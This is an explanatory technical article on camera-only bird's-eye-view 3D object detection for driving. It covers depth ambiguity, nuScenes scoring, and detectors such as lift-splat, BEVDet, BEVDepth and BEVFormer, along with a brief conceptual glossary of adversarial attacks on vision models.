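# Camera-only bird's-eye-view 3D perception for driving and its security weaknesses

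## What camera-only driving perception has to work out

Camera-only 3D perception is the part of a driving system that finds the vehicles, people and obstacles around a car from camera images alone. Research set-ups usually have six cameras that together cover every direction. The cameras are calibrated, meaning that their focal lengths, positions and viewing directions are known, so the software can compute the line in space along which light reached any point in an image. From the six images, the software has to produce a list of 3D boxes, each with a position, length, width, height, heading and class, such as car, pedestrian or traffic cone.

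Many recent camera-only systems first turn the images into a top-down map of the scene, called a bird's-eye view (BEV), and look for objects there. They rely on neural networks throughout, and it is well known that someone can make neural networks that process images give wrong answers by carefully altering the input. Since 2023, a number of studies have measured how vulnerable BEV systems are to such alterations.

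### Why a single image leaves distance open

A camera image keeps the direction of everything in the scene and loses the distance. The pinhole model of a camera, the standard simplification, puts this in one line:

z = f · H / h

Here z is the distance to the object, H its real height in metres, h its height in the image in pixels, and f the focal length, also in pixels. The software has f and can measure h, but z and H are both unknown, so this one equation is not enough to find either.

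An object's height in a single image does not determine its distance, because a small object nearby can appear as tall as a larger one farther away. The front camera in nuScenes, the public driving dataset used in most of this research, takes images 1,600 pixels wide that span 70 degrees, which implies a focal length of about 1,140 pixels. An object 1.5 m high at 20 m, roughly a car, is then 1,140 × 1.5 / 20, or about 86 pixels tall in the image. An object 3 m high at 40 m, such as a delivery lorry, is also about 86 pixels tall. Six cameras give limited help because neighbouring front and side cameras overlap by only about 15 degrees, which leaves most objects in a single image at any moment.

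Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, call the problem ill-posed because scenes of different sizes can produce identical pictures. Networks get round this by learning cues from large amounts of data, such as perspective and occlusion (near things covering far ones). A network trained on thousands of cars has in effect learned how tall cars are, which supplies the missing H. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the scene matches the training data. Liu and colleagues note that early networks trained on indoor pictures failed on street scenes, and vice versa, partly because a change of focal length alters the relation between image and distance.

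Small errors in the measured quantities cause large errors in distance. *GUPNet++* (2023), a paper on a detector that works from one image at a time, reports its average errors in estimating the height of cars on KITTI, an older driving dataset from Karlsruhe, as 3.1 pixels in the image and 8 cm in real height. In the worked case, the same pixel error would change the distance estimate for the car at 20 m by about three quarters of a metre. At 40 m, where the car is only 43 pixels tall, the change would be about three metres, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error. These distance errors are only a rough guide, since KITTI's camera is different from the one in the worked case.

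Replacing a detector's distance estimates with the true distances shows how much of its error comes from distance alone. *Learning Geometry-Guided Depth via Projective Modeling for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) ran this test on a single-image detector. Using its own distance estimates, the detector scored 11.84% average precision (a measure explained below) on objects of moderate difficulty. It scored 14.06% when given the objects' true sizes and 70.91% when given their true distances.

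Using the pinhole relation also introduces a smaller error. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection*, show that detectors which put the height of the 2D outline into the formula get the distance to the object's nearest corner instead of its centre. The difference is half the object's extent along the line of sight, which is more than two metres for a 4.5 m car seen from behind, and it remains even when every input is exact. Unlike the scale ambiguity, this error can be corrected geometrically from the object's length, width and heading, although the detector must estimate those too.

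### Lidar, and why some makers do without it

Lidar, by contrast, measures distance directly by sending out laser pulses and timing their return (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). The round trip to an object 20 m away takes about 0.13 microseconds. The lidar on the nuScenes cars is accurate to 2 cm at ranges up to 70 m and returns as many as 1.4 million points a second (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*).

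The first reason to leave out lidar is cost. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists cameras' low deployment cost as an advantage, along with the dense semantic information in their images, meaning the colour and texture that show what an object is. Cameras also detect distant objects well and, unlike lidar, can read traffic signs. Lidar returns thin out with distance, so a faraway bicycle may produce only a few.

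Tesla is the best-known carmaker to have adopted camera-only perception. Just Auto dates the start of its move from cameras plus radar to cameras alone to mid-2021. At the time, IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, objected to lidar's high cost, while critics objected that his plan lacked redundancy, since a car with one kind of sensor has nothing to fall back on when that sensor performs poorly. Most other self-driving projects combined cameras with radar and lidar. Tesla has kept its camera-only approach. In its July 2025 shareholder update, Tesla (2025) described the system behind its new robotaxi service in Austin as "a camera-only architecture with neural networks". The driver-assistance software in privately owned Teslas also relies on cameras, and drivers must actively supervise it, according to Tesla's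 *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page.

Ordinary driving gives the critics' worry some support, even without an attacker. A camera depends on the light and contrast in the scene. In October 2026 Tesla extended the Austin service by an hour, to 11 pm, and Musk said the main obstacle to later hours was the risk of running over pets that are hard to see in the dark. Lambert points out that lidar handles such cases well. The US road-safety regulator has also widened an investigation into whether Tesla's software detects when fog or sun glare has degraded the cameras' view. The investigation now covers more than 3.2 million vehicles, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

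"Camera-only" describes the system when it runs, but many camera-only models are trained with lidar data. Either people used lidar to help draw the 3D boxes that serve as correct answers, or the models are trained to match their distance estimates to lidar measurements.

### The bird's-eye-view grid and the three stages

The simplest way to build a 3D detector from cameras is to predict 3D boxes from each of the six images separately, then merge the six lists. This monocular design is workable, but merging is awkward when, for example, a bus alongside the car fills parts of two images. A rule must then determine whether the two partial detections are the same bus.

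A BEV grid removes the seam by combining evidence from all the cameras in one place. *Multi-camera Bird's Eye View Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Unger, Gosala and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical grid of 200 by 200 cells, each covering half a metre by half a metre of ground, so that the grid spans a 100 m square with the car in the middle. Each cell holds features, a list of numbers the network uses to describe that patch of ground and the space above it. A car fills a few dozen cells and a pedestrian less than one, and Unger and colleagues think this resolution is too coarse for city driving. Some designs use 7.5 cm cells instead, which takes more computing time.

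The idea of a top-down view predates the neural networks that now produce it. The parking display in many cars warps the camera images as if everything in them lay flat on the road, a method called inverse perspective mapping. This works well enough for painted lines, but it badly distorts anything that stands up from the road, so it does not suit automated driving.

The grid is useful to the rest of the driving system because it is measured in metres. A car driving away stays the same size on the grid, whereas it shrinks in a camera image. The software that predicts where other road users will go and the planner that picks a path between them both need positions on the ground, and the planner can use distances on the grid for braking. Lidar and radar measurements are also easy to place on the grid, so it gives the sensors a common frame. The system can also combine grids over time, by shifting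 the previous moment's grid to account for the car's own motion and merging it with the current one, which is called temporal fusion.

A camera-only detector has to move image features onto the bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, which is hard because the images don't record distance. *Delving into the Devils of Bird's-eye-view Perception* (2022), a survey, puts recovering the lost 3D information first among the field's core problems. Camera-only BEV detectors divide the work into three stages.

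The first part is the image encoder, or backbone, a 2D neural network that turns each camera image into features. The same encoder usually processes images from all six cameras. Unger and colleagues note that BEV systems usually reuse networks such as ResNet and Swin, which researchers developed for ordinary image tasks, because extracting features from a picture is much the same in both settings. Next, lifting, or view transformation, moves the features from the images into the grid, either by estimating a distance for each image location or by starting from each grid cell and looking up its image features. Last, a detection head processes the grid and outputs the boxes. Several BEV detectors borrow their heads from lidar detectors, whose data already had a top-down form.

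### nuScenes and its two scores

To make nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues drove two cars through Boston and Singapore and chose 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. Each car carried six cameras, a lidar and five radars. Annotators drew 3D boxes around objects twice per second of recording, about 1.4 million boxes in all. About 12% of the data comes from night driving and 19% from rain. The six cameras cover 360 degrees, while those of the larger Waymo Open Dataset cover only about 240. Unger and colleagues give this difference in coverage as part of the reason BEV research settled on nuScenes. *OmniScene* (2025) still treats nuScenes as a standard benchmark.

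Detectors on nuScenes get two scores, the first of which is mean average precision (mAP). For mAP, Caesar and colleagues count a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre on the ground, and they score thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m separately. Many benchmarks instead require the predicted and true boxes to overlap sufficiently, which is harsh on small objects because a pedestrian's box placed slightly too far back may not overlap the true one at all. The worked case shows why the choice matters for cameras, since a car whose distance is wrong by three metres counts as found at the 4 m threshold and as missed at the other three.

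Once detections have been matched to real objects, precision is the share of detections that have a match, and recall is the share of real objects that have one. A ghost object, meaning a detection of something that doesn't exist, lowers precision, while a missed object lowers recall. A detector that reports only its highest-confidence detections will have high precision and low recall. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, excluding the part where either falls below 10%. The mAP is the mean of AP over the four thresholds and ten object classes.

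The second score, the nuScenes detection score (NDS), adds the quality of the boxes. For detections that match a real object within 2 m, the benchmark computes five average errors: position in metres, size (one minus the overlap of the boxes after lining them up), heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and attribute, which covers such things as whether a pedestrian is standing or sitting. The formula is

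NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + the sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error))]

mAP and box quality thus each make up half the score. For example, *OmniScene* lists the driving model UniAD with an mAP of 0.380 and errors of 0.684, 0.277, 0.383, 0.381 and 0.192. Subtracting each error from one and adding the results gives 3.083. Adding five times the mAP, which is 1.9, and dividing the total by ten gives a score of 0.498.

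The "min" in the formula caps each error at 1. MonoDIS, the best camera entry in the 2019 nuScenes challenge, had an average speed error of 1.55 m/s and scored zero for speed, as it would have with an error ten times as large. The five errors also cover only the objects that the detector found. A detector that misses most of the cars on the road can therefore keep part of its NDS from accurate boxes around the rest, unless its recall for a class drops below 10%, when the benchmark sets that class's errors to 1. For this reason, it is better to judge an attack by both mAP and NDS.

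The camera-based MonoDIS had almost the same mAP as PointPillars, a fast lidar detector (30.4% against 30.5%), but they did well on different classes. PointPillars was far ahead on cars (68.4% against 47.8%) and pedestrians. MonoDIS was ahead on traffic cones and bicycles, scoring 24.5% against 1.1% on the latter, though Caesar and colleagues add that its training gave extra weight to rare classes. PointPillars had the higher NDS, 45.3% against 38.4%, mainly because it located objects and estimated their speeds more accurately.

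Models have improved a good deal since then. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested seven models on the nuScenes validation set. Several of these models also appear in the attack studies. The scores are percentages, measured on unaltered images.

| Model | Sensors | Explicit BEV map | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
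| FCOS3D | cameras | no (monocular) | 29.8 | 37.7 |
| BEVDet | cameras | yes | 29.2 | 37.2 |
| BEVDepth | cameras | yes | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| DETR3D | cameras | no | 34.7 | 42.2 |
| BEVFormer | cameras | yes | 37.0 | 47.9 |
| TransFusion | cameras and lidar | no | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| BEVFusion | cameras and lidar | yes | 68.5 | 71.4 |

Adding lidar nearly doubles the mAP of the best camera-only model in this comparison. The BEV map makes much less difference. BEVDet, which has one, scores slightly below the monocular FCOS3D. Zhu and colleagues chose models of similar size and tried to rule out differences in training technique, so their figures are not each design's best results. They class DETR3D, which keeps no grid, as a model without BEV, while Xie and colleagues count it as a BEV detector.

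### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The idea comes from image classification, the task of naming what a picture shows. Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 and Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014 showed that a small, carefully chosen change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. A 3D detector can make more kinds of error. Xie and colleagues separate attacks on classification, which make the detector assign an object the wrong class, from attacks on localisation, which give the object's box the wrong position, heading or speed.

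Attacks also differ in what they change. A pixel perturbation slightly changes the whole image, within a budget that limits the change to each pixel. Zhu and colleagues use budgets of up to 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale for each colour value, and such changes are hard for a person to notice. An adversarial patch covers only part of an object or scene and is not designed to be invisible. Gupta and Passerone (2026) make the same distinction for traffic signs in their survey of vehicle security, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*.

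Whether an attack uses a pixel perturbation or a patch affects how far an experiment's results apply to real roads. As Xie and colleagues concede, an attacker would have to alter the camera images in real time to use a pixel perturbation on a moving car. That would require already having access to the car's electronics. Pixel-perturbation tests are still worth running because they probe how badly a model can fail in the worst case. A patch could in principle be printed and attached to the back of a van, but many patch experiments only paste the pattern into the image file, so it doesn't undergo the changes of light, angle and distance that a printed sheet would.

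The remaining terms describe what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its internal numbers, and can calculate which changes to the image will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model. One option is then a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares the attack on an available model and hopes it also works on the target. The seven models in the table are all research models that anyone can study, but the software in a production car is normally private. For an outsider trying to fool a production car, a strong white-box result on a research model is therefore of limited use unless the attack transfers.

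## Building the bird's-eye view by estimating depth

One way to move image features onto the BEV grid is to estimate how far away each part of an image is and place its features at that distance. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, introduced the version of this idea that most depth-based detectors still build on. They wanted a single network that they could train all the way from camera images to the finished map. The monocular design merges its cameras' results by fixed rules, so errors in the merged result can't feed back into training and the system never learns the best way to combine its cameras. Detectors leave out the "Shoot" step, in which a planner scores possible paths for the car on the finished map.

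### Lift and splat, step by step

The image encoder outputs a coarse array of features, where each location corresponds to a small patch of the image. For each location, the network predicts a context vector, c, which is a list of numbers describing what the patch shows. It also predicts a depth distribution, α, which assigns probabilities that add up to 1 across a fixed set of distances, such as 5 m, 6 m and 7 m.

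The lift step creates one point for every candidate distance on the line of sight through the location. The point at distance d gets the context vector multiplied by that distance's probability:

c_d = α_d · c

Every point on the line therefore carries the same context vector, scaled by the probability the network assigns to that point's distance. If all the probability falls on one distance, the point there gets the whole vector and the others get nothing. If the probability is uniform, all the points get an equal share, which is how an earlier method, the Orthographic Feature Transform (OFT), always spread its features. Lift-splat can also produce any distribution in between, so it can keep several distances in play when the image doesn't settle which is right.

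Working out where the points lie in space takes only geometry. The camera's intrinsic parameters, mainly its focal length and image centre, give the direction of the line of sight. Its extrinsic parameters, meaning its position and orientation on the car, convert from the camera's coordinates to the car's. For the image location (u, v) and distance d, the position is

p = E⁻¹ (d · I⁻¹ [u, v, 1])

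where I is the matrix of intrinsic parameters, E the matrix of extrinsic ones, and d the distance along the camera's viewing axis. As long as the cameras don't move on the car, each point always falls in the same place. Only c and α change from one frame to the next, and both come from the image.

In the splat step, each grid cell acts as a pillar of unlimited height. The method assigns every point to its nearest pillar and adds up the features of all the points in each pillar, including points from different cameras, without a separate merging rule. The drawback is that the pillars ignore height, so the features of a bridge land in the same cells as those of a car beneath it.

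A second network then processes the grid much as it would an image, and a head produces the output. Philion and Fidler's head did segmentation, marking the cells that vehicles, road surface or lane lines occupy, but a detection head can replace it. Philion and Fidler used no depth sensor, even in training, so the network learned its depth distributions only from errors in the final map.

### Counting the points and following one of them

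Philion and Fidler shrank and cropped each image to 128 by 352 pixels. Their image network outputs features at one sixteenth of that resolution in each dimension, according to *BEVDet* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which reused the network's design. Each camera therefore has 8 × 22 = 176 feature locations. The candidate distances run up to 45 m in steps of 1 m, and Philion and Fidler's formula gives 41 of them. One camera thus produces 176 × 41 = 7,216 points, and six cameras produce 43,296.

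The grid has the typical 200 by 200 half-metre cells, or 40,000 in all, so there is about one point per cell on average, but the points are spread very unevenly. If a camera's 70-degree view is divided into 22 columns, neighbouring columns are more than one cell apart beyond about 8 m and about 1.3 m apart at 20 m, so many distant cells get no points.

As an example, take a patch on the back of a car, 228 pixels to the right of centre in the front camera's original 1,600-pixel-wide image. For simplicity, suppose the camera is at the centre of the grid and looks straight ahead. With a focal length of 1,140 pixels, the line of sight to the patch moves 1 m to the right for every 5 m forward. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to a depth of 20 m, 0.2 to 21 m and 0.1 to 22 m.

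The point at 20 m then lies 4 m to the right, 40 cells ahead and 8 across, and receives the context vector multiplied by 0.7. The points at 21 m and 22 m fall 42 and 44 cells ahead, still in the eighth column, and their multipliers are 0.2 and 0.1. If the first number in the context vector is 2.0, the three cells get 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2, added to any contributions from other points. The cells 41 and 43 ahead get nothing from this location because the distances go up in steps of 1 m and the cells are half a metre long.

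### What a depth error does

Suppose an object is straight ahead at 20 m but the network estimates 25 m. With half-metre cells, the feature lands ten cells too far away. For a patch to one side, as in the example above, it also lands two cells too far to the right. The feature may still correctly describe the back of a car. If the final box follows the feature, its 5 m error exceeds the loosest nuScenes threshold of 4 m, so the benchmark counts both a missed object at 20 m and a false detection at 25 m. An attack that changed the depth distribution could misplace features in the same way.

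An error of this size is easy to make, since by the pinhole relation it only takes mistaking a car 1.5 m high for one about 1.9 m high. *BEVDepth* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2022) measured depth errors on the nuScenes validation set. In a plain lift-splat detector, the average error over all parts of the objects was about three times the true distance, and the error at the best-estimated location on each object was 38%. Training the depth estimate on lidar measurements, as described below, reduced these errors to 23% and 10%. At 20 m, a 23% error is 4.6 m, or about nine cells, so the example is close to average even for the lidar-trained network.

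Yet the plain detector still worked, and Li and colleagues tested why by replacing its depth distributions. Two of the tests used random distributions that stayed fixed throughout training and testing, one spreading the probability over a range of distances and the other putting it all on a single distance. Another test used true depth from lidar. The scores are percentages, and the position error is the average for detected objects.

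| Depth used | mAP | NDS | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by the detector | 28.2 | 32.7 | 0.77 m |
| Random, spread out | 24.5 | 29.0 | 0.84 m |
| Random, single distance | 17.6 | 22.4 | 0.92 m |
| True depth from lidar | 47.0 | 51.5 | 0.39 m |

Replacing the learned depth with spread-out noise lowered mAP by only 3.7 points. Li and colleagues suggest that a spread-out distribution nearly always leaves some of the feature at the right distance, and that the detection head can use it despite a lot of clutter at other distances. Consistent with this, putting all the weight on one random distance lowered mAP more. The rest of the network had also trained on the fixed random values and could adapt to them, so the test doesn't show that a trained detector would tolerate a sudden change in its depth estimates.

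The last row shows how much accuracy the detector lost because of poor depth estimates. Philion and Fidler's results also suggest that poor depth limits accuracy. They scored segmentation by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. Lift-splat reached 32.1% for vehicles, only two points more than OFT, which doesn't estimate distance. A network using a single lidar scan reached 44.5%.

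### BEVDet adds a detector

Huang and colleagues turned lift-splat into a 3D detector, BEVDet, mostly from existing parts. BEVDet keeps lift-splat's view transformation and its second network, which runs on the grid, and takes its detection head from the lidar detector CenterPoint. Combined without further changes, these parts performed badly. Validation mAP reached 23.0% early in training and then fell to 17.4%, a sign of over-fitting, meaning the network was memorising its training examples.

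Huang and colleagues attributed part of the problem to a shortage of training data for the layers that work on the grid. Each moment of driving supplies six images but only one grid, so these layers get a sixth as many examples as the image encoder. Randomly flipping, cropping and rotating the training images, the usual remedy, hardly helped. Lift-splat reverses these changes before it places the features, since otherwise they would land in the wrong cells, so the objects stay in the same places on the grid. Huang and colleagues therefore also flipped, rotated and rescaled the grid itself, together with the true boxes. With both kinds of change, the final mAP rose to 31.2%.

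BEVDet also removes duplicate detections differently. Detectors tend to output several boxes for one object, and a standard clean-up step deletes any box that overlaps a more confident one. Seen from above, a pedestrian is smaller than one of BEVDet's 0.8 m cells, so two boxes for the same person may not overlap, and the duplicate remains as a false detection. BEVDet enlarges small boxes before comparing them, which raised average precision from 29.7% to 34.5% for pedestrians and from 42.5% to 50.0% for traffic cones.

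BEVDet was fast for its time. A small version, BEVDet-Tiny, scored 31.2% mAP and 39.2% NDS on the validation set at 15.6 frames a second. The monocular detector FCOS3D scored 29.5% mAP and 37.2% NDS at 1.7 frames a second, though on images with about eight times as many pixels. On the test set, a larger version of BEVDet reached 42.2% mAP and 48.2% NDS, which put it first among camera-only detectors in late 2021.

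BEVDet estimated position and speed better than FCOS3D but attributes worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that attributes depend on appearance, which is easier to judge in the camera image than in the bird's-eye view. BEVDet's speed estimates were still poor, with an average error of 0.98 m/s on the test set, because a single frame doesn't show motion, so its successor BEVDet4D added an earlier frame.

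### BEVDepth trains its depth estimates on lidar

BEVDet, like the original lift-splat, learns depth only through errors in its final predictions. Li and colleagues' BEVDepth instead trains the depth estimates directly on lidar measurements. It projects the lidar points into each camera image, using the known positions of the sensors, and discards those that fall outside the image. For each image location it keeps the nearest lidar distance, and the network learns to assign most of its probability to that distance. After training, the detector runs on cameras alone.

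BEVDepth makes two other changes. It feeds the camera's parameters into the part of the network that estimates depth, because the nuScenes cameras don't all have the same focal length. It also adds a few layers after lifting that can correct some misplaced features by moving them along the line of sight. A version of these layers that couldn't pass information between distances brought almost no gain, which suggests that the improvement comes from the correction along the line of sight.

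The plain detector scored 28.2% mAP. Adding the lidar training raised the score to 30.4%, then the camera parameters raised it to 31.4% and the extra layers to 32.2%. Together, the three changes achieved about a fifth of the gain from using true depth, which had raised the same detector to 47.0%. A second frame added less than a point of mAP but raised NDS from 36.7% to 44.2%, because the detector could now estimate speed.

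Lidar training also made the detector less sensitive to changes in image size. Li and colleagues trained both versions on images of one size and tested them on smaller and larger ones. The version without lidar training lost much more accuracy. They take this as a sign that its depth estimates had over-fitted, because it had never learned to estimate a sensible distance for most image locations.

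On the nuScenes test set, BEVDepth scored 50.3% mAP and 60.0% NDS. With a different image encoder, it reached 52.0% mAP and 60.9% NDS. BEVDepth was the first camera-only detector to reach 60% NDS, about six months after BEVDet scored 48.2%.

### Better depth and a fuller grid

Later detectors improved the depth estimate. BEVStereo compares two frames, which a moving camera captures from different places, and SOLOFusion extends the comparison to a long run of past frames, according to *HV-BEV* (2024). BEVNeXt smooths the depth estimates across neighbouring image locations of similar colour, which keeps the estimates on one object consistent. *GeoBEV* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares these models with its own on the validation set. All the scores below are for a ResNet-50 image encoder and images of 256 by 704 pixels.

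| Model | Frames | Main addition | mAP | NDS | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 1 | detection from a lift-splat grid | 29.8 | 37.9 | 0.73 m |
| BEVDepth | 2 | depth trained on lidar | 35.1 | 47.5 | 0.64 m |
| BEVStereo | 2 | depth from two frames | 37.2 | 50.0 | 0.60 m |
| SOLOFusion | 17 | depth from many frames | 42.7 | 53.4 | 0.57 m |
| BEVNeXt | 8 | smoother depth | 45.6 | 56.0 | 0.53 m |
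| GeoBEV | 8 | fuller grid, depth labels for whole objects | 47.9 | 57.5 | 0.50 m |

Better depth explains only part of this progress, because the later models also use more frames, and the last two start from an image encoder with extra training on camera images. With two frames and without that training, GeoBEV scores 41.5% mAP, 4.3 points more than BEVStereo. With eight frames, it slightly exceeds the 47.0% that Li and colleagues' plain detector reached from a single frame with true depth.

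GeoBEV fills the empty cells by reversing the last step of lift-splat. For each camera, it adds up the lifted features over the height of the image, which gives a fan-shaped map of columns and distances. Then, for every cell of the square grid, it looks up the matching place in the fan and averages the values around it. Every cell within view of a camera gets a value, however fine the grid is.

GeoBEV also changes the depth labels that the network learns from. A laser pulse stops at the first surface it hits, so lidar measures the distance to the near side of a car but not how far back the car extends. A network that learns only from these distances places all of the car's features at its near surface. GeoBEV instead treats every distance inside the object's true 3D box as correct, except where something else hides the object. Its depth scores no longer have to add up to 1, so the features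 can fill the full length of the car. A BEVDepth model scored 33.7% mAP on its own, 36.3% with only the fuller grid added, 35.9% with only the new labels, and 38.1% with both.

Lu, Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Toward Real-world BEV Perception*, also set out to fill the gaps, by making use of how uncertain each depth estimate is. They add that lift-splat can give very different probabilities to neighbouring distances, which makes the grid features unstable. Their model, GaussianLSS, predicts a depth distribution as before and then reduces it to a mean and a variance:

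μ = Σ P_i d_i

σ² = Σ P_i (d_i − μ)²

Here P_i is the probability of distance d_i. For the image location in the example above, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for 20, 21 and 22 m, the mean is 20.4 m and the standard deviation, σ, is 0.66 m. GaussianLSS does the same calculation in three dimensions, which gives a fuzzy ellipsoid stretched along the line of sight. The model then spreads the features smoothly over the cells beneath the ellipsoid. The less certain the distance, the longer and fainter the resulting spot.

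A mean and a variance can't describe every kind of uncertainty, however. A patch on the edge of a car may cover both the car at 20 m and a wall at 30 m. If the network gives each distance a probability of one half, the mean is 25 m, where there is nothing. Lift-splat would instead put half of the feature at each correct distance. Lu and colleagues find that differing means in neighbouring patches distort the map, and they combine grids of three resolutions to reduce the effect. Even so, GaussianLSS predicts object shapes less accurately than methods that start from the grid and look up image features.

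GaussianLSS did well in segmentation, reaching a vehicle IoU of 38.3%, against 35.8% for FIERY, an earlier depth-based model. PointBEV, which starts from the grid, reached 38.7% but ran at 32 frames a second, against 80 for GaussianLSS. Beyond 30 m, where distance is hardest to judge, GaussianLSS was more accurate than PointBEV. It did not improve detection, scoring 26.6% mAP and 34.0% NDS in Lu and colleagues' own test, slightly below BEVDet's 28.3% and 35.0%.

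### Where depth-based detectors stand

Among purely depth-based detectors, GeoBEV has the highest nuScenes test score in these comparisons, with 57.9% mAP and 66.2% NDS. The detectors above it either use no lifted map or combine one with a different method. *RoPETR* (2025), for example, describes a detector that uses learned vectors for possible objects to look up image features directly. The detector scored 61.9% mAP and 69.0% NDS, which rose to 64.8% and 70.9% with larger images and predictions combined over several altered copies of each input.

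*Bridging Perspectives* (Käppeler, Çiçek and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its detector, DualViewDistill, builds a lift-splat grid using depth estimates trained on lidar. The grid is good for position but loses fine detail, so the detector's object vectors draw on both the grid and the original images. DualViewDistill scored 62.1% mAP and 69.5% NDS on the test set.

The gap between these scores and GeoBEV's overstates the difference between the methods, since RoPETR and DualViewDistill used a much larger image encoder, ViT-L. The validation results are closer when the methods share an encoder (ResNet-101) and image size. GeoBEV has 52.6% mAP and 61.5% NDS, DualViewDistill has 53.2% and 62.5%, and Sparse4Dv3, the detector without a grid that Käppeler and colleagues started from, has 53.7% and 62.3%. On the test set, adding the grid to Sparse4Dv3 reduced its position error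 from 0.38 m to 0.36 m, but mAP fell by 0.9 points and NDS hardly changed. For the strongest detectors, then, the lifted map mainly helps to locate objects that they would have detected without it.

*CAM3DNet* (2026), which also works with object vectors, reports 57.1% mAP and 64.1% NDS on the test set, slightly less than GeoBEV, although it is newer.

Some work from 2026 improves depth estimates using information from outside the current images. *Leveraging Previous-Traversal Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a detector that lifts image features onto a grid and adds a stored map of 3D points from earlier drives along the same road. The car needs no precise lidar depth during the drive. The stored map helps because a parked car's position is easier to judge when the positions of the kerb and buildings are already known. However, the method depends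 on an earlier drive having recorded that road.

Depth estimation remains the weak point of this approach. *Instance-Guided Radar Depth Estimation for 3D Object Detection* (2026) attributes the limited accuracy of BEV detectors to their depth estimates and uses radar to improve them. According to *Benchmarking Multi-View BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole and Fisheye Cameras* (2026), depth is harder to estimate with fisheye cameras because they strongly distort the image to cover a wide angle.

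Researchers studying how BEV systems fail also still use the original lift-splat. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, chose it as a test model because it keeps the image features, grid features and final output clearly separate. They could therefore add noise to the camera images and compare how well they could repair the damage at each stage.

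## Building the bird's-eye view by looking up image features

BEVFormer fills the same kind of grid as lift-splat but works in the opposite direction. It starts from each cell of the map, calculates where that spot would appear in the camera images, and collects the image features there. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) uses the term forward projection for moving features from image to map, as lift-splat does, and backward projection for BEVFormer's method.

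Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed *BEVFormer* to build a map without relying on estimated depth, because the detection head adds its own errors to those of the depth estimate. *BEVFormer* instead uses attention, an operation in which a network computes a weight for each feature in a set and adds up the weighted features.

### Following one cell

BEVFormer's default grid for nuScenes has 200 by 200 cells, each 0.512 m across, and reaches 51.2 m from the car in each direction. Every cell has its own BEV query, a vector of 256 numbers that the network learns in training. The query determines which image features the cell collects and how much weight each one gets.

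The car is at the centre of the grid, so the position of a cell in metres is

x' = (x − 100) × 0.512

y' = (y − 100) × 0.512

where x counts cells from left to right and y counts them from back to front. The cell with x = 108 and y = 139 is 4.10 m to the right and 19.97 m ahead. That is almost exactly where lift-splat put most of the feature for the back of a car in the earlier example.

A cell marks a patch of ground, but an object standing there can appear at various heights in the image. BEVFormer therefore places four reference points on a vertical line through the cell, at fixed heights spread evenly from −5 m to 3 m. It then projects each point into the cameras:

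d · [u, v, 1] = T · [x', y', z', 1]

Here z' is the height of the reference point, (u, v) is its image position, and T is the camera's projection matrix, which combines its intrinsic and extrinsic parameters. The distance d follows from the geometry, so the network doesn't have to estimate it. Lift-splat uses the same formula in the opposite direction.

Suppose again that the front camera is at the origin and looks straight ahead. With a focal length of 1,140 pixels, all four points fall 234 pixels to the right of the image centre. The points at heights of 3 m and 0.33 m fall 171 and 19 pixels above the centre, and those at −2.33 m and −5 m fall 133 and 285 pixels below it. For each cell, BEVFormer uses only the cameras that have it in view, usually one or two.

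BEVFormer does not simply read the features at these four places. From the query, it computes four small offsets around each point and a weight for each offset, then adds up the features at the shifted positions. It does this several times in parallel with different offsets. For a cell with query q, the result is

(1 / number of cameras that see the cell) × Σ over those cameras, Σ over the four heights, of attention(q, projected point, image features)

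The offsets matter in this example because, if the camera is 1.5 m above the road, none of the four points lands on a 1.5 m high car at that spot. The car fills the part of the image from the centre line down to 86 pixels below it, and the nearest point is 19 pixels above its roof. Li and colleagues tested a version that read features only at the projected points, and it scored an NDS of 42.3%, against 44.8% with the offsets.

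BEVFormer repeats the lookup in six layers, each refining the result of the one before. A detection head then predicts bounding boxes for objects from the finished map, and a second head can mark the road and lane lines.

A method that skips the depth estimate still has to work out how far away each object is. All the points on one line of sight project to the same pixel, so the cells at 10 m, 20 m and 40 m along that line can all look up the same features from the back of a car. Lift-splat uses its depth distribution to divide the features among those cells. BEVFormer has to learn from its training boxes which cell should respond, using cues such as whether the car's size in the image fits the cell's distance. Li and colleagues still describe finding accurate 3D positions from 2D images as an unsolved challenge.

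### Reusing the previous map

BEVFormer also saves the map from the previous time step and uses it to build the next one. A car driving at 10 m/s covers 5 m, or about ten cells, in the half second between two labelled nuScenes frames. BEVFormer therefore first shifts and rotates the saved map to match the car's motion, so that a parked van occupies the same cells in both maps.

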